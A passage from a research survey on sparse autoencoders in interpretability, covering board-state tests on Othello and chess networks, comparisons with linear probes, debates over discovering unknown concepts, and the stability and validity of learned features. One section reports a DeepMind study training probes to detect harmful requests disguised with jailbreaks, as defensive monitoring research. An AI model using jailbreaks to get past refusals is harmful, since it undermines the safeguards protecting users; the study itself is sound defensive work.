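Early in 2024, researchers tested the method on Othello, checking its results against the known board. Each of the 64 squares has three possible states, which gives 192 facts to find. The researchers first trained linear probes, which detected 180 of these facts with an AUROC above 0.9. (AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen case where the fact holds scores higher than one where it doesn't, so guessing gives 0.5.) The 12 exceptions all concerned the four central squares. The researchers then trained a sparse autoencoder with 1,024 features on the activations after layer 6 and counted how many of the 180 facts a single feature could detect with an AUROC above 0.9.

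Only nine features did, and all nine concerned whether a square was empty. The best feature for an occupied square reached 0.86, for a corner. These cases are easy because a square is empty if its name has not yet appeared in the list of moves, and nobody can flip a disc in a corner. None of the nine features required the network to work out which discs had changed colour.

A later account of the same work reports classifiers for 33 square states. Both figures are correct. Readers of the first results suggested looking at earlier layers and letting the encoder and decoder have different weights, which the original design had forced to be equal. These changes raised the count to 33, still with one feature per fact and the same threshold. Most of the gain seems to have come from the choice of layer, since separate weights made only a small difference.

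The poor results might have been due to the network, a less well-trained copy of Othello-GPT that predicted illegal moves 5% of the time, far more often than the original. But another group that used the original network reported very similar results after layer 6.

### When a feature means "A and B"

One feature from the early Othello test suggests a better explanation. It was strongly active when the five squares from F2 to F6 were all white, and more weakly active when E2 to E6 were all white. The feature is easy to interpret and clearly concerns the board, but the test did not count it because it is a poor classifier for any one of those squares.

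Take a feature that is active exactly when two facts, A and B, are both true. Suppose that in 1,000 positions A is true 400 times, and that B is also true in 100 of those. The feature's precision for A, the share of its activations on which A is true, is 100 out of 100. Its recall, the share of A's occurrences that it catches, is only 100 out of 400. The F1 score, which combines the two, is

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 1 \times 0.25}{1 + 0.25} = 0.40$$

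and its AUROC for A is only about 0.63, because it is silent on most positions where A holds. The early test would have rejected it. But suppose the dictionary also has features for "A and C", "A and D" and "A and E", and that at least one of the four is active on 380 of the 400 positions. The rule "A is true if any of these is active" then has perfect precision, a recall of 0.95 and an F1 score of 0.97. The dictionary contains almost everything there is to know about A without having a feature for A.

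The sparsity penalty encourages such features. If A and B have directions at right angles and both have strength 1, the penalty for separate features is $2\lambda$. Their sum has length 1.41, so the penalty for a single feature along it is only $1.41\lambda$. The saving is larger in the toy case with three variables, where $d_1 + d_2$ has length 1 and the penalty for a combined feature is half that for two separate ones. TopK training also favours combined features, because each takes up one of the $K$ places instead of two. Combined features are only worthwhile if the combination is common enough, but in Othello neighbouring discs often have the same colour. And since every square is always in one of three states, a dictionary with one feature per square state would not be very sparse, as it would need 64 active features on every move.

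### Two ways to score a dictionary

Karvonen and colleagues scored dictionaries on single features and on combinations of features. They defined a little over 1,000 facts about the board that a program can check. For chess, 768 state that a certain piece is on a certain square, and 140 concern strategy, such as whether a square is under threat or a piece is pinned (unable to move without exposing the king behind it). For Othello there are 128, because they left out empty squares. They trained more than 500 autoencoders for each game, with 4,096 or 8,192 features, on the residual stream after the sixth layer.

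Coverage measures whether single features match single facts. For each fact $g$ in a set $G$, one takes the feature with the highest F1 score and then averages these scores over all the facts:

$$\text{Coverage} = \frac{1}{|G|} \sum_{g \in G} \max_i F_1(f_i;\, g)$$

A feature counts as "on" when its strength exceeds some fraction of its maximum, and Karvonen and colleagues used whichever fraction gave the best result.

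Board reconstruction allows features to work together. On 1,000 games, Karvonen and colleagues noted every fact that each feature indicated with at least 95% precision, whatever its recall. On another 1,000 games, they predicted that a fact was true whenever at least one of its precise features was on, and compared the resulting board with the real one. These are the best scores for the positions of pieces:

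| | Autoencoder, untrained network | Autoencoder, trained network | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage, chess | 0.11 | 0.48 | 0.98 |
| Coverage, Othello | 0.27 | 0.52 | 0.99 |
| Reconstruction, chess | 0.01 | 0.85 | 0.98 |
| Reconstruction, Othello | 0.08 | 0.95 | 0.99 |

Reconstruction is much higher than coverage in both games, as one would expect if many features mean "A and B". Karvonen and colleagues give this explanation, citing a feature for a white pawn on e4 together with a white knight on f3. The low scores for untrained networks show that the autoencoders mostly picked up something the trained networks had learned. But the probes did better on every measure, so the autoencoders missed some of what the networks represent. The chess figures are also less certain than they look, because an appendix gives lower scores for the same type of fact, 0.67 for reconstruction and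 0.41 for coverage.

Karvonen and colleagues ignored chess pieces still on their starting squares when they scored board reconstruction. Under this rule, an autoencoder trained after the first layer, where the network has computed little about the board, scored only 0.01. Its score rose to 0.52 when they included those pieces, because early in a game one can guess most of the board from the move number alone.

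The strategic facts in chess show a wide range:

| Fact | Linear probe | Reconstruction | Coverage | Coverage, untrained network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *En passant* capture available | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.06 |
| The player to move has a queen | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| Squares under threat | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.71 | 0.60 |
| The player to move could give check | 0.93 | 0.27 | 0.54 | 0.52 |
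| Fork (one piece attacks two others) | 0.68 | 0.13 | 0.38 | 0.07 |
| Pin | 0.67 | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.25 |

The *en passant* feature is a success, since the untrained network has almost nothing like it. The high score for queens means little by comparison. The most worrying case is whether a player could give check. A linear probe recovers this well, so the network contains the information, but the best single feature is hardly better than one from an untrained network. Even the probe is mediocre for forks and pins, so the network may not represent them linearly.

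### Later comparisons

The coverage score for Othello is probably too low. *From States to Dynamics* notes that the evaluation code masks empty squares but still divides by 192 facts instead of 128, so no dictionary can score above 0.667. If this applies to the 0.52 that Karvonen and colleagues reported, the best features had an average F1 score of about 0.78. The probe's 0.99 is above the 0.667 limit, so it must have been calculated differently. The gap between features and probes would then be about 0.2 rather than 0.47.

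*From States to Dynamics* also ran the evaluation on eight types of autoencoder, each with 8,192 features and roughly 180 to 260 of them active at a time. The reconstruction scores ranged from 0.464 to 0.938, so the type of autoencoder matters a great deal even when sparsity is similar. The paper also tested whether illegal moves can be detected without labels, by measuring how much the activation changes from one move to the next. The change tends to be unusually small after an illegal move. This method gave an AUROC of 0.68 in the residual stream and about 0.75 in the feature strengths of a gated autoencoder, compared with 0.94 for a probe trained on labelled moves. Some of the other autoencoders also improved on the residual stream.

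Du, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *How GPT Learns Layer by Layer*, compared sparse autoencoders with linear probes at all eight layers of an Othello network. The probes became more accurate with depth. The autoencoder features that best classified a square's state were concentrated on corners and edges in the first layer, and on central squares and edges in the second and fourth. Du and colleagues conclude that autoencoders give more distinct and disentangled features than probes do. But their autoencoder maps count features that classify a square well, while their probe maps count neurons that point in a similar direction to the probe. These are different quantities, and no score compares how much of the board each method recovers.

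Du and colleagues also looked for features that predict whether a disc is stable, meaning that nobody can flip it for the rest of the game. These were most common in layers 2 to 4, but varied between training runs. The best ones may detect something simpler than stability. By the labelling rule, a disc in a corner is always stable, and so is an edge disc next to a stable one. One feature in layer 2 predicted stability at a corner with an AUROC of 0.95, which fell steadily along the edge to 0.85 five squares away. A feature that detected only whether the corner was occupied would give much the same pattern. Du and colleagues suggest that stability may be a mixture of simpler features like this.

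*Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) also requires high precision, for an agent that plays a game other than Othello or chess. For human-defined concepts, such as which shape the agent selected, it measures how many of the agent's decisions are covered by precise features. Its autoencoder also had to predict the agent's actions from its features, which should favour variables that affect behaviour.

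The 192 separate facts may not be the right answer key. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (2026) notes that squares and colours are distinct concepts, so the network might combine a code for the square with a code for its state. *From States to Dynamics* tested a probe built this way. It had 58% as many weights as an ordinary linear probe and was right on 99.2% of squares, against 99.4% for the ordinary probe. A dictionary could therefore fail to match the 192 facts and still reflect how the network organises the board.

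However, the network doesn't appear to keep a second copy of the board. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) removed each square's probe directions from the activations and trained new linear probes. Their accuracy fell from 99.4% to 33%, no better than guessing among the three states. Features such as "F2 to F6 are all white" must therefore use the same directions as the probes, at least to the extent that they carry linear information about single squares.

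### What a partial board implies for unknown variables

The reconstruction score of 0.95 overstates what someone could learn about a variable nobody has named. To use a feature for "knight on f3 and bishop on g4" in the reconstruction, Karvonen and colleagues compared it with the true boards of 1,000 games and recorded that it was precise for the knight. Researchers have no true values to compare with for an unanticipated variable, so they would have to read the top examples of many features and notice that they share a part. This is possible, but much harder than reading one feature at a time. Coverage is probably the better guide to how often a single feature would be enough, though even it is somewhat generous, since it uses labels to choose the best feature out of thousands.

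Researchers also can't easily tell a good dictionary from a poor one when they don't know the correct variables. Autoencoders with 4,096 and 8,192 features looked equally good on the usual measures, which are the number of active features and how well the network performs when the rebuilt activation replaces the original. Only coverage and reconstruction showed that the larger ones recovered more of the board. A researcher studying a language model, which has no known board to check against, could choose the worse dictionary without realizing it.

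So a missing feature is weak evidence that the network doesn't represent a variable. The first Othello dictionary had no good feature for the colour of any disc, although a linear probe could recover the colours of nearly all of them. A clear feature is stronger evidence of a variable, especially if nothing like it appears in an untrained network and steering with it changes behaviour as predicted. Sparse autoencoders are therefore more useful for finding candidate variables than for showing that a network tracks nothing else.

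## If simple probes do better, why use sparse autoencoders?

Language models have no known board state to score a dictionary against, but researchers can test whether sparse autoencoders help with a practical task. Three groups did this in early 2025, and simpler methods did better each time. But each test started with a concept that the researchers already knew and had labelled examples of. Some researchers now argue that sparse autoencoders are better suited to finding concepts that nobody has specified.

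### Probing on 113 datasets

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) compares ordinary probes with sparse autoencoder probes on 113 datasets, each with a yes-or-no question about pieces of text, such as whether a headline made the front page. The researchers ran a version of Gemma 2 on each text and recorded the activation at the last token. They trained five ordinary methods, including logistic regression (a standard linear probe), to predict the answer from that activation. For the sparse autoencoder probes, they compared each feature's average strength on training texts with the answer yes and on those with the answer no. They kept the 16 or 128 features whose two averages differed most and fitted a logistic regression to those features' strengths.

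Kantamneni and colleagues expected that limiting a probe to a few sparse autoencoder features would help most when the data were poor. A probe that can use every number in an activation may learn accidental patterns in a small or faulty dataset. If features correspond to real concepts, a probe that uses only a few of them should have fewer such patterns to learn. The researchers therefore cut the training set to as few as two examples, made one answer much rarer than the other, flipped up to half of the labels, or changed the type of text between training and testing.

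The study measured whether adding sparse autoencoder probes to five ordinary methods improved results. For each dataset, it selected the method that did best on validation data and recorded that method's score on separate test data. Adding a method can lower the recorded score. If a sparse autoencoder probe beats logistic regression by 0.92 to 0.91 in validation but loses by 0.88 to 0.90 in the test, the recorded score is 0.88 instead of 0.90. With plentiful, balanced data, sparse autoencoder probes did best in validation on 14 of the 113 datasets, and adding them lowered the average test score slightly. With scarce or unbalanced data, they were selected on up to 40 datasets, again without any meaningful gain. In direct comparisons with logistic regression, sparse autoencoder probes did no better on noisy labels and often did worse when the type of text changed.

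One of these failures occurred because the feature's description was too broad. The feature was described as "mentions of living rooms", but it tracked an English expression. It identified English sentences containing that phrase with an AUROC of 0.99. On French translations the score fell to 0.64, because the feature was not active on the French phrase at all.

Researchers at Anthropic had reported a slight advantage for sparse autoencoder probes, using each feature's highest strength anywhere in the text. When Kantamneni and colleagues used the same method, the share of datasets on which sparse autoencoders won rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. But the ordinary probes still used only the last token. When they also used the whole text, learning which tokens to give the most weight, the share fell to 8.7%.

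### Harmful requests in disguise

In a progress report, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2025) on Google DeepMind's interpretability team describe testing whether probes could recognise when a user is asking for something harmful, a task directly useful for safety. They trained the probes on 4,046 prompts, some of which included jailbreaks (text meant to get around a model's refusals). They then tested the probes on 3,850 prompts from other datasets, with jailbreaks that were not in the training data. Some test prompts looked harmful but were not, such as those that only asked the model to put a harmful request into capital letters.

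A linear probe was almost perfect, even on the new jailbreaks, and the best single autoencoder feature did worse. Probes that combined five or more features were nearly perfect on familiar kinds of prompt but transferred less well to new ones, which is the opposite of what the team had predicted. Training the autoencoders further on chat conversations narrowed the gap but did not close it. The team could not tell whether the autoencoders had failed to learn the concept of harmful intent or whether the model has no single such concept and the linear probe was using a mixture of many others.

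The team decided to give research on sparse autoencoders lower priority, citing this test, similar results from other groups and the small number of convincing successes. They thought the field had somewhat over-invested in the method, but they still expected it to help with exploratory work on puzzling model behaviour.

### Poor directions or poor names?

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, compared methods on detecting a concept in a text and on steering a model to include the concept in its replies. They used 500 concepts for each layer they studied, taken from published descriptions of sparse autoencoder features. A language model wrote examples of each concept, and 144 examples per concept were available for training. For steering, another language model rated each reply 0, 1 or 2 on how well it included the concept ($c$), followed the user's instruction ($i$) and read as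 fluent text ($f$). The overall score is the harmonic mean,

$$\frac{3}{1/c + 1/i + 1/f}$$

so ratings of 1, 2 and 2 give 1.5, and a single zero gives zero.

| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Asking a language model in words | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Difference between average activations with and without the concept | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Counting words in the text | 0.914 | not tested |
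| Sparse autoencoder, feature chosen by its description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Sparse autoencoder, feature chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |

Counting words scored 0.914 in detection without using a network's activations, so detection was not a demanding test of what a network represents. The two rows for sparse autoencoders are more informative. The score rose from 0.695 to 0.917 when Wu and colleagues chose the best feature using labelled examples instead of the published descriptions, so most of the sparse autoencoder's poor result in detection came from those descriptions. They acknowledge that these automatic descriptions tend to be about particular words and to miss more abstract concepts.

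Better selection did not improve steering in their tests, but it did in a later study. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, named features by matching them to the tags that users put on posts in 11 Stack Exchange forums. For several forums, steering with the best-matched features came close to LoRA, a lightweight form of fine-tuning that scored 0.615 in AxBench, but it still did worse than asking for the concept in the prompt. The comparison with AxBench favours the features, because Jørgensen and Hansen kept only the 50 best matches and tuned the steering strength separately for each. The result is nevertheless further evidence that the directions were often better than their names. Both repairs relied on labelled examples, which is a problem for anyone looking for unanticipated variables.

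### Concepts as inputs and concepts as outputs

*Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2026) is the best-known defence of the method. Peng and colleagues point out that in detection and steering the concept is an input. For example, someone asks whether a text mentions dogs, or tells a model to be less sycophantic. In other tasks the concept is the output, as when a researcher wants to know which properties of a headline attract readers, or which concepts a model uses when it adds two numbers. They argue that the negative results come from the first kind of task and the notable successes from the second.

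They also explain why sparse autoencoders should do worse when the concept is known. A feature's strength is computed from the activation, so it cannot contain information that the activation lacks, and imperfect reconstruction means some information is lost. A good selection of features could still make it easier to learn a classifier from a few examples. But any advantage has to come from that selection, and an ordinary probe can already learn what to select from labelled examples. For steering, the main alternative is a prompt, and developers train chat models to follow prompts.

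A dictionary can also score badly against human labels because it matches the network closely. A commenter on the DeepMind report imagined a model with a concept close to, but not the same as, harmful intent. A feature for the model's concept would score worse than a probe trained on the human concept, even though the feature describes the model better. Similarly, an autoencoder that had found Othello-GPT's "mine" and "theirs" would score badly on "black" and "white".

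Peng and colleagues call a concept "unknown" when the researcher cannot say beforehand that it answers the question, although the concept itself may be familiar. Their example is surprise, which everyone understands but which a researcher might not have expected to predict clicks on headlines. This fairly weak sense of "unknown" covers many unanticipated variables, but not the attack on computer memory that Christiano and colleagues imagined, for which people have no concept.

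### From headlines to hypotheses

Their main evidence is HypotheSAEs, a 2025 method by Movva and colleagues that starts from a collection of texts and a number for each text, such as how many readers clicked on a headline. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) describes the method in three steps. First, a sparse autoencoder turns an embedding of each text (a list of numbers that summarises its meaning) into feature strengths. A statistical procedure then picks the features that best predict the target number. Finally, a language model compares texts that strongly activate each chosen feature with texts that do not activate it, and writes the difference as a hypothesis, such as "headlines that express surprise get more clicks".

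According to Peng and colleagues, this method produced more statistically significant hypotheses than prompting a language model, topic modelling, counting short phrases, or selecting directly from the embeddings without an autoencoder. Human raters also found its hypotheses more helpful. Movva co-wrote both papers, so the evidence is not independent of the argument.

A large dictionary will also produce false leads. If 10,000 features had no connection with clicks, about 500 would still pass a test at the usual 5% level. To reduce this problem, researchers can select a few features on one part of the data and test them on another, where only about one in 20 useless hypotheses should pass by chance. *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025) likewise argues for both generating and testing hypotheses on a large scale. A hypothesis can also pass for the wrong reason. If surprising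 headlines mostly appear in the entertainment section, readers may be responding to the section rather than the surprise. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation* accounts for such factors when it selects features.

*Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (Jiang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) uses the approach to compare language models by their replies. It generated the hypothesis that Grok-4 explicitly asks users for more context, and lists a difference of 45.6 against GPT-5. Lewis Smith and Neel Nanda, who worked on the DeepMind report, are co-authors. Peng and colleagues also cite work on the human ratings used to train chat models. It found that raters often preferred toxic replies and tended to reject those that stressed environmental sustainability.

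Most of these discoveries are about texts or the people who rate them. *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) notes that HypotheSAEs, for example, describes a labelled dataset and does not analyse how a classifier behaves. A study by Lindsey and colleagues, which Peng and colleagues also cite, is closer to the subject of hidden variables. It used a close relative of sparse autoencoders and found that a feature for "rabbit" was active in a model before the model began the line of verse that would end with that word. Further interventions supported the conclusion that the model had planned its rhyme.

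HypotheSAEs also had a click rate for every headline, which it used to choose which features to keep, although nobody had labelled the headlines for surprise. A researcher looking inside a network for a variable that nobody has anticipated may have no such measure to guide the choice.

### Could the discovery claim fail?

Researchers can score a probe by counting the texts it misclassifies, but they usually can't score a discovery method on the important concepts it misses, because nobody has a list of what it should have found. If supporters of sparse autoencoders respond to every failed test by saying that the method is really for discovery, they risk making their claim that it is useful impossible to refute.

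Peng and colleagues reply that researchers can check discoveries. Once a hypothesis is in words, they can label new texts for the concept directly, without using the activations. If the feature was unreliable, the hypothesis will fail. This is a good answer for false discoveries, but it does not help with missed ones. If a feature tracks something that predicts clicks but a language model gives it the wrong name, the hypothesis will fail the check and researchers will miss the real pattern. AxBench suggests that wrong names are common.

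Some of the earlier evidence against the method also comes from discovery tasks. Kantamneni and colleagues looked for faults in their own datasets, including one for telling ChatGPT's text from text written by people. On that task, a feature that was mostly active on punctuation scored 0.82, which led them to notice that the machine-written texts tended to end in a full stop and the human ones in a space. They then showed that an ordinary probe would have given the same clue, because it responded most strongly to punctuation when they ran it over 2.8 million tokens of other text. Finding such cues can be the main purpose of a study. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) searches for signs of machine-written text in the same general way, and the full stops show how easily such a sign can come from the way a dataset was assembled.

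In another dataset, which labels sentences as grammatical or not, a single feature seemed to conflict with many of the labels. Three language models voted on 1,000 of the sentences, and the majority contradicted 25% of the labels. Logistic regression also picked out many of the sentences with doubtful labels, but the single feature was considerably more accurate on those where the vote contradicted the label. This may be because the feature's direction was fixed before anyone used the faulty labels, whereas logistic regression had learned from them.

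In both cases, though, the researchers found the problem with a sparse autoencoder and only afterwards showed that a probe could have revealed it. By then they knew the problem was there, which made it much easier to find. Similarly, the DeepMind team learned from a feature for question marks that only their harmless training prompts contained questions, and they were not sure they would have noticed this with linear probes alone. They removed this and other differences in format before comparing the methods, which probably helped the linear probe too.

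### Marks and the DeepMind team

Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher, argued with members of the DeepMind team about what their test had shown. One team member distinguished three early hopes for sparse autoencoders: that they would find unknown concepts, represent each one crisply, and break a model's activations down completely. The team member said that finding unknown concepts still looked promising and that the test was aimed at the other two hopes.

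Marks disagreed that the experiment tested even those. He thought that even a perfect sparse autoencoder might not produce probes that transfer better to new data. In his view, the experiment tested a claim about classification, that classifiers generalise better when they depend on a few sensible concepts. The DeepMind side replied that their decision was also based on failures on other tasks and known defects such as missing features. They said they would have accepted a slightly worse result, but that such a clear gap suggested the autoencoders had not found the right concepts.

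Marks seems right that the test could not refute the hope of a complete breakdown into concepts. The reply is still a reasonable practical judgement, because simple probes detect harmful requests better and with less compute.

Marks also thought discovering unexpected problems accounts for only about 35% of the expected value of interpretability. He put more weight on cases where people know the concept but cannot collect examples that isolate it. One example is the difference between a model reporting what it thinks is correct and reporting what it thinks the human believes, which is close to Christiano and colleagues' problem of the two reporters. Such cases complicate Peng and colleagues' division. The concepts in the three negative studies were both known and labelled, so those studies provide little evidence about known concepts that nobody can label. Marks's own demonstration removed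 the influence of gender from a classifier of professions without using gender labels, though he conceded that deleting gendered words had since worked well on the same task.

### What a fair comparison would need

Another participant in the discussion grouped sparse autoencoders with clustering and other general methods for finding patterns without labels. They wrote that it was unclear whether sparse autoencoders generate better hypotheses than the alternatives, some of which need no access to a model's activations and no expensive training beforehand. Marks accepted the comparison with clustering and said he had always treated sparse autoencoders that way.

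A fair test would therefore give several methods the same data and the same budget, with autoencoder training counted against it. Someone would plant patterns or hidden variables in advance without telling the searchers, so that they could count both misses and false finds. Clustering the same activations would show whether assuming sparsity adds anything. Where labels for some target exist, researchers could also check this by running an ordinary probe over a large body of text and reading the examples it responds to most strongly.

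The most important competitor is probably a language model that reads the raw texts and proposes explanations, because comparing against it shows whether the activations are needed. In an audit that Marks helped to run, searching a model's training data by meaning was a strong alternative to sparse autoencoders. However, a method that reads only text is at a disadvantage in finding a network's own variables. For example, a list of Othello moves looks the same whether the network stores "black" or "mine". Sparse autoencoders should have their clearest advantage here, but the head-to-head comparisons that Peng and colleagues cite in favour of them are about finding what predicts an outcome in a set of texts.

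## Is a learned feature really a variable of the model?

If sparse autoencoders are mainly useful for discovery, it matters whether their features come from the network or from the method. The learned features depend on the network, the text used to produce the activations, the design of the encoder and the random initialization. Researchers have varied each of these to see how much the features change.

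### The same data with a different random seed

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two autoencoders on the same activations in the same order, changing only the random starting weights. The activations came from one MLP in Pythia 160M, a small open language model, and each autoencoder had about 32,000 features.

Since features come out in no particular order, Paulo and Belrose used an algorithm to match the two dictionaries' features one-to-one, with the highest possible average cosine similarity. They ran it once on the encoder weights and once on the decoder directions. They counted a feature as shared if it got the same partner both times, with a similarity of at least 0.7 each time.

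By this definition, the two dictionaries shared only 42% of their features. Dictionaries of 131,000 features for Llama 3 8B, a larger model, shared 30%. Comparing more runs slowly increased the share of features with a counterpart. With nine autoencoders for the smaller model, about 35% of the features in a typical run still had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

Some of the unshared features are interpretable. One was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Given this description, a language model could tell texts where the feature was active from texts where it was inactive with a score of 0.865, where 1 is perfect. The feature's partner in the other dictionary had a cosine similarity to it of 0.10 and a quite different description. The second run may have missed a real variable. When a feature fails to reappear, this is therefore better evidence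 that dictionaries are incomplete than that the feature is false. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up activation space rather than a full list of the features a model uses.

The instability also depends on the settings. Longer training increased the overlap, while larger dictionaries reduced it. ReLU autoencoders with a sparsity penalty were more stable than TopK ones. Earlier studies of GPT-2 with smaller ReLU dictionaries found that more than 90% of features were shared. Published dictionaries can also look more consistent than they are when they start from the same seed. Paulo and Belrose learned that every autoencoder in Gemma Scope, a large public collection from Google DeepMind, did so.

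### Networks that have learned nothing

A feature could reappear in every run and still reflect the text instead of anything the network learned. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested for this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* by training autoencoders on Pythia models with random weights. In one version, they replaced every weight with noise of the same mean and variance as the trained weights. A language model then described 100 features from each autoencoder, and the researchers scored how well each description predicted which tokens activated the feature.

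In the largest model, with 6.9 billion parameters, the scores for trained and random networks overlapped. The scores were further apart in smaller models. Scores fell to near chance only in a control where each token received a new random embedding every time it appeared.

A possible explanation is that text is already sparse, because any particular word is rare. Suppose the network's input is $x = Dz$, where $z$ lists the few words or properties present and the columns of $D$ are their directions. A random layer that multiplies the input by a table of weights $W$ gives

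$$Wx = (WD)z$$

Only the directions have changed, so an autoencoder can still recover the sparse list $z$. Real layers are not linear, but in toy experiments by Heap and colleagues, random nonlinear layers also seemed to preserve this structure or even strengthen it.

Trained and random models did differ in the range of tokens their features responded to. In trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range, while in random models they stayed concentrated on one token or a few. Heap and colleagues stress that their result is about average scores and does not show that autoencoders learn nothing extra from trained models. A feature for a single word is more suspect than one for a fact the network would have to compute. The need for computation may also explain why untrained networks did so much worse in the chess tests, since a list of moves does not directly state what is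 on most squares.

### Random dictionaries

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained network and randomised parts of the dictionary. They worked mainly with a Gemma 2 model and dictionaries of 73,728 features. In the "frozen decoder" version, training could not change the features' random directions. In the "frozen encoder" version, it could not change the random weights that largely determine when each feature is active. In the "soft-frozen" version, each direction could move but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.

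With about 160 active features, a fully trained JumpReLU autoencoder explained 85% of the variance in the activations. The soft-frozen version explained 79%, but the frozen decoder and frozen encoder versions explained only 58% and 60%, respectively. The two frozen versions also scored lower on a causal test, which measured whether changing some features could make the model place Paris in Japan without also changing other attributes, such as the language it gave for Paris. Full training scored about 0.72 to 0.74, the soft-frozen version up to 0.78, and the two frozen versions about 0.6.

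The soft-frozen version is less random than it sounds. Let $r$ be a feature's starting direction and $u$ any direction at a right angle to it. Training can move the feature to

$$d = 0.8r + 0.6u$$

which has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with $u$. These activations have 2,304 numbers, so two random directions typically have a similarity of only about 0.02. The soft-frozen features had plenty of room to learn, and their good scores do not show that random directions would do as well.

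The results for detecting a concept are harder to dismiss. When Korznikov and colleagues chose the single best feature for each concept, full training and the frozen decoder both scored 0.70, and the frozen encoder scored 0.65, where guessing would score 0.50. Some of the tens of thousands of features in a large dictionary will correlate with almost any concept, so finding a good classifier among them is weak evidence that the network has a corresponding variable. Korznikov and colleagues present their work as a criticism of current evaluations, not as a verdict on the method.

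### Splitting and absorption

Even when a feature reflects something real, its boundaries may come from the dictionary. A larger dictionary may replace one feature with several narrower ones, which researchers call splitting. In absorption, a specific feature takes over some of the inputs that a general one would otherwise cover. Paulo and Belrose mention a feature for words that start with L, which may not activate on "lion" because the dictionary also has a feature for that word.

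Suppose a network represents "starts with L" along one direction and everything else about lions along a perpendicular one, so the activation is (1, 0) for "lamp" and (1, 1) for "lion". A dictionary could have one feature for each direction. It could also keep the "starts with L" feature but have a "lion" feature that points along the diagonal, so that the "lion" feature also encodes the first letter.

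| Word | Activation | Strengths with separate features (L, lion) | Strengths with absorption (L, lion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| lamp | (1, 0) | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| lion | (1, 1) | 1, 1 | 0, 1.41 |

Both dictionaries rebuild both activations perfectly, but absorption lowers the sparsity penalty on "lion", as combined features do in Othello. Training therefore pushes toward the second dictionary. Absorption is possible whenever one property always implies another, however rare the first property is.

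The encoder can produce this pattern with weights of (1, −1) for the L feature, which give a weighted sum of 1 for "lamp" and 0 for "lion". A linear probe along the original L direction would give 1 for both words. Someone who read only the examples that activate the L feature would see only words starting with L, and could wrongly infer from the feature's inactivity on "lion" that the network does not represent that word's first letter.

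Splitting raises a different problem, because the number of variables appears to depend on the dictionary's size. Leask and colleagues found in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* that a second autoencoder, a "meta-SAE", could break features down further. If neither the large nor the small dictionary has the correct units, a researcher has to choose the level of detail that suits the question.

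### The shapes an encoder can separate

The type of encoder also affects which concepts a feature can isolate. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) shows that each design has a built-in assumption about how concepts are arranged in activation space. A ReLU or JumpReLU feature is active on one side of a flat boundary, so it can isolate a concept only if such a boundary separates that concept from all the others.

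Suppose a network stores how many guards are in a building as a position along a line, with none at 0, a few at 1 and many at 3. A ReLU feature can pick out "many" by being active only above 2, but no ReLU feature can pick out "a few", because any that is active at 1 and inactive at 3 is also active at 0. A dictionary can still represent "a few" with two features, since it is the case where a feature for "some guards" is active and one for "many guards" is not. TopK encoders mainly separate concepts by angle, which doesn't help here because "a few" and "many" lie in the same direction.

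In a two-dimensional test with artificial clusters, ReLU and JumpReLU features reached an F1 score of 1 for a cluster that a flat boundary could isolate, but at most 0.5 for one that it could not. TopK is limited in another way because it allows the same number of active features on every input. Hindupur and colleagues tested it on five clusters that varied along 6, 14, 30, 62 and 126 dimensions. TopK explained 80% of a cluster's variance only when it had more active features than the cluster had dimensions.

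Their alternative, SpaDE, activates features according to the distance between an activation and a set of learned reference points. It reached an F1 score of 1 on both clusters in the two-dimensional test, but it assumes that concepts are separated by distance, and it can produce features that are too specialised. Each encoder therefore has its own built-in assumption, of the kind Locatello and colleagues proved necessary. A dictionary of separate directions fits poorly with concepts such as the days of the week, which can form a circle.

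### Features that disappear under paraphrase

Small changes in wording can also switch off a TopK feature. *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often a feature that was active on a text stayed active on a paraphrase. The study trained autoencoders on GPT-2 with three dictionary sizes and three values of $k$, the number of features that TopK keeps.

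For rare features, those active on 0.5% to 5% of activations, the average fell from 64.5% with $k = 32$ to 49.7% with $k = 128$. Dictionary size made little difference. Reconstruction improved as $k$ rose, so choosing $k$ for the best reconstruction would have made rare features less reliable.

Keeping more features makes them less stable because the cutoff moves down to where many features have nearly equal scores. If the last feature kept has a score of 0.041 and the next has 0.040, a slight change in wording can swap them. Features closest to the cutoff dropped out 94.1% of the time, compared with 0.6% for those farthest from it. Huang and colleagues added a training objective that keeps features near the cutoff ranked above their competitors, which raised the stability of rare features by 8.83 percentage points on new texts.

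Some features that switch off when a text is paraphrased may be working correctly, because a feature for a particular phrase should switch off when the phrase changes. But a feature for a variable such as whether a character is lying should respond the same way to a paraphrase. If it doesn't, a researcher who checks only one wording could miss the variable.

### A dictionary made from known variables

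In language models, researchers can check a dictionary more directly on a task whose variables they already understand. *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2025) used sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to", which GPT-2 Small should complete with "Mary". Earlier research had identified three relevant variables: the name that appears once, the repeated name and the order of the two names.

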